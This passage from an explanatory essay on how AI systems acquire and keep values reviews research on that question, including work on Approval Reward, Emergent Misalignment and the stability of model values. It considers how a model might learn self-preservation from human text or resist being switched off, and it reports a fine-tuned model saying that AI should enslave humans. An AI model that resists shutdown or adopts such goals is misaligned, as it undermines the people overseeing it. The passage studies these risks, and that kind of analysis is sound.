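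A machine without Approval Reward would also reflect on its desires differently. Byrnes thinks people are often happy for their values to change because those they admire approve of open-mindedness. By contrast, a machine that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting this, because wanting it makes the machine more likely to find a cure. Reflection would make it better at pursuing the desires it already has and would seldom lead it to disown them, so it would come much closer than people do to having a fixed objective.

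Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learners kept doing what an absent caregiver wanted only if they had an internal substitute for the caregiver's rewards, which gives Byrnes some support. Their experiment also suggests that a simpler mechanism than Approval Reward might be enough, at least on a small grid. Either way, designers have to build the mechanism in. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to build Approval Reward into a machine, and that it might work differently in something that did not grow up with a human body among other people.

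He treats language models separately. They learn to imitate text written by people who have Approval Reward, and they show some of the same behaviour. He takes no position on whether this behaviour would last as they became more powerful, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general AI.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more optimistic about language models. A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies, and natural selection has given it internal warnings of danger. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen traces all values back to such mechanisms. Language models have no body to maintain, produce text for other people's purposes, and get their goals from what users ask, so he concludes that they have no drive to survive or dominate. But they learn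 from human writing, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. The remaining task, in his view, is to make sure they apply those values intelligently.

Language models may be able to pursue goals of their own, even though Heylighen is probably right that they did not get their values as animals did. Deep Blue had no body to maintain either, and it found ways to win that its programmers had not foreseen. A system trained to finish long tasks might resist being switched off because it couldn't finish them afterwards. Dearnaley points out that human writing is full of people who want to survive, and that a model trained to imitate them will often imitate this too. If a model can learn honesty from text without any drive to be honest, it can also learn self-preservation from text.

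Evidence on how stable language models' expressed values are is mixed. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices fitted a single utility function better and were less often circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan and colleagues found that the cultural values models seemed to express changed a great deal with the format of the questions. Both findings can be true, because a model may answer consistently within one format but differently in another, much as the students' prices were consistent with each other but shifted with an irrelevant number.

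Further training can also change a model's values in ways that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to about a fifth of their selected questions on other subjects, sometimes saying that AI should enslave human beings. The original model almost never gave harmful answers to these questions. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class. So the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant to be, and not only how to write insecure code.

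In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was worded, while the human participants did not. If Ruth asked one of these models whether the council should let Peter off, and Martin asked whether it should fine him, both could get the answer no. The researchers traced this tendency to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Companies have since replaced the models in all these studies, and newer ones may be more consistent.
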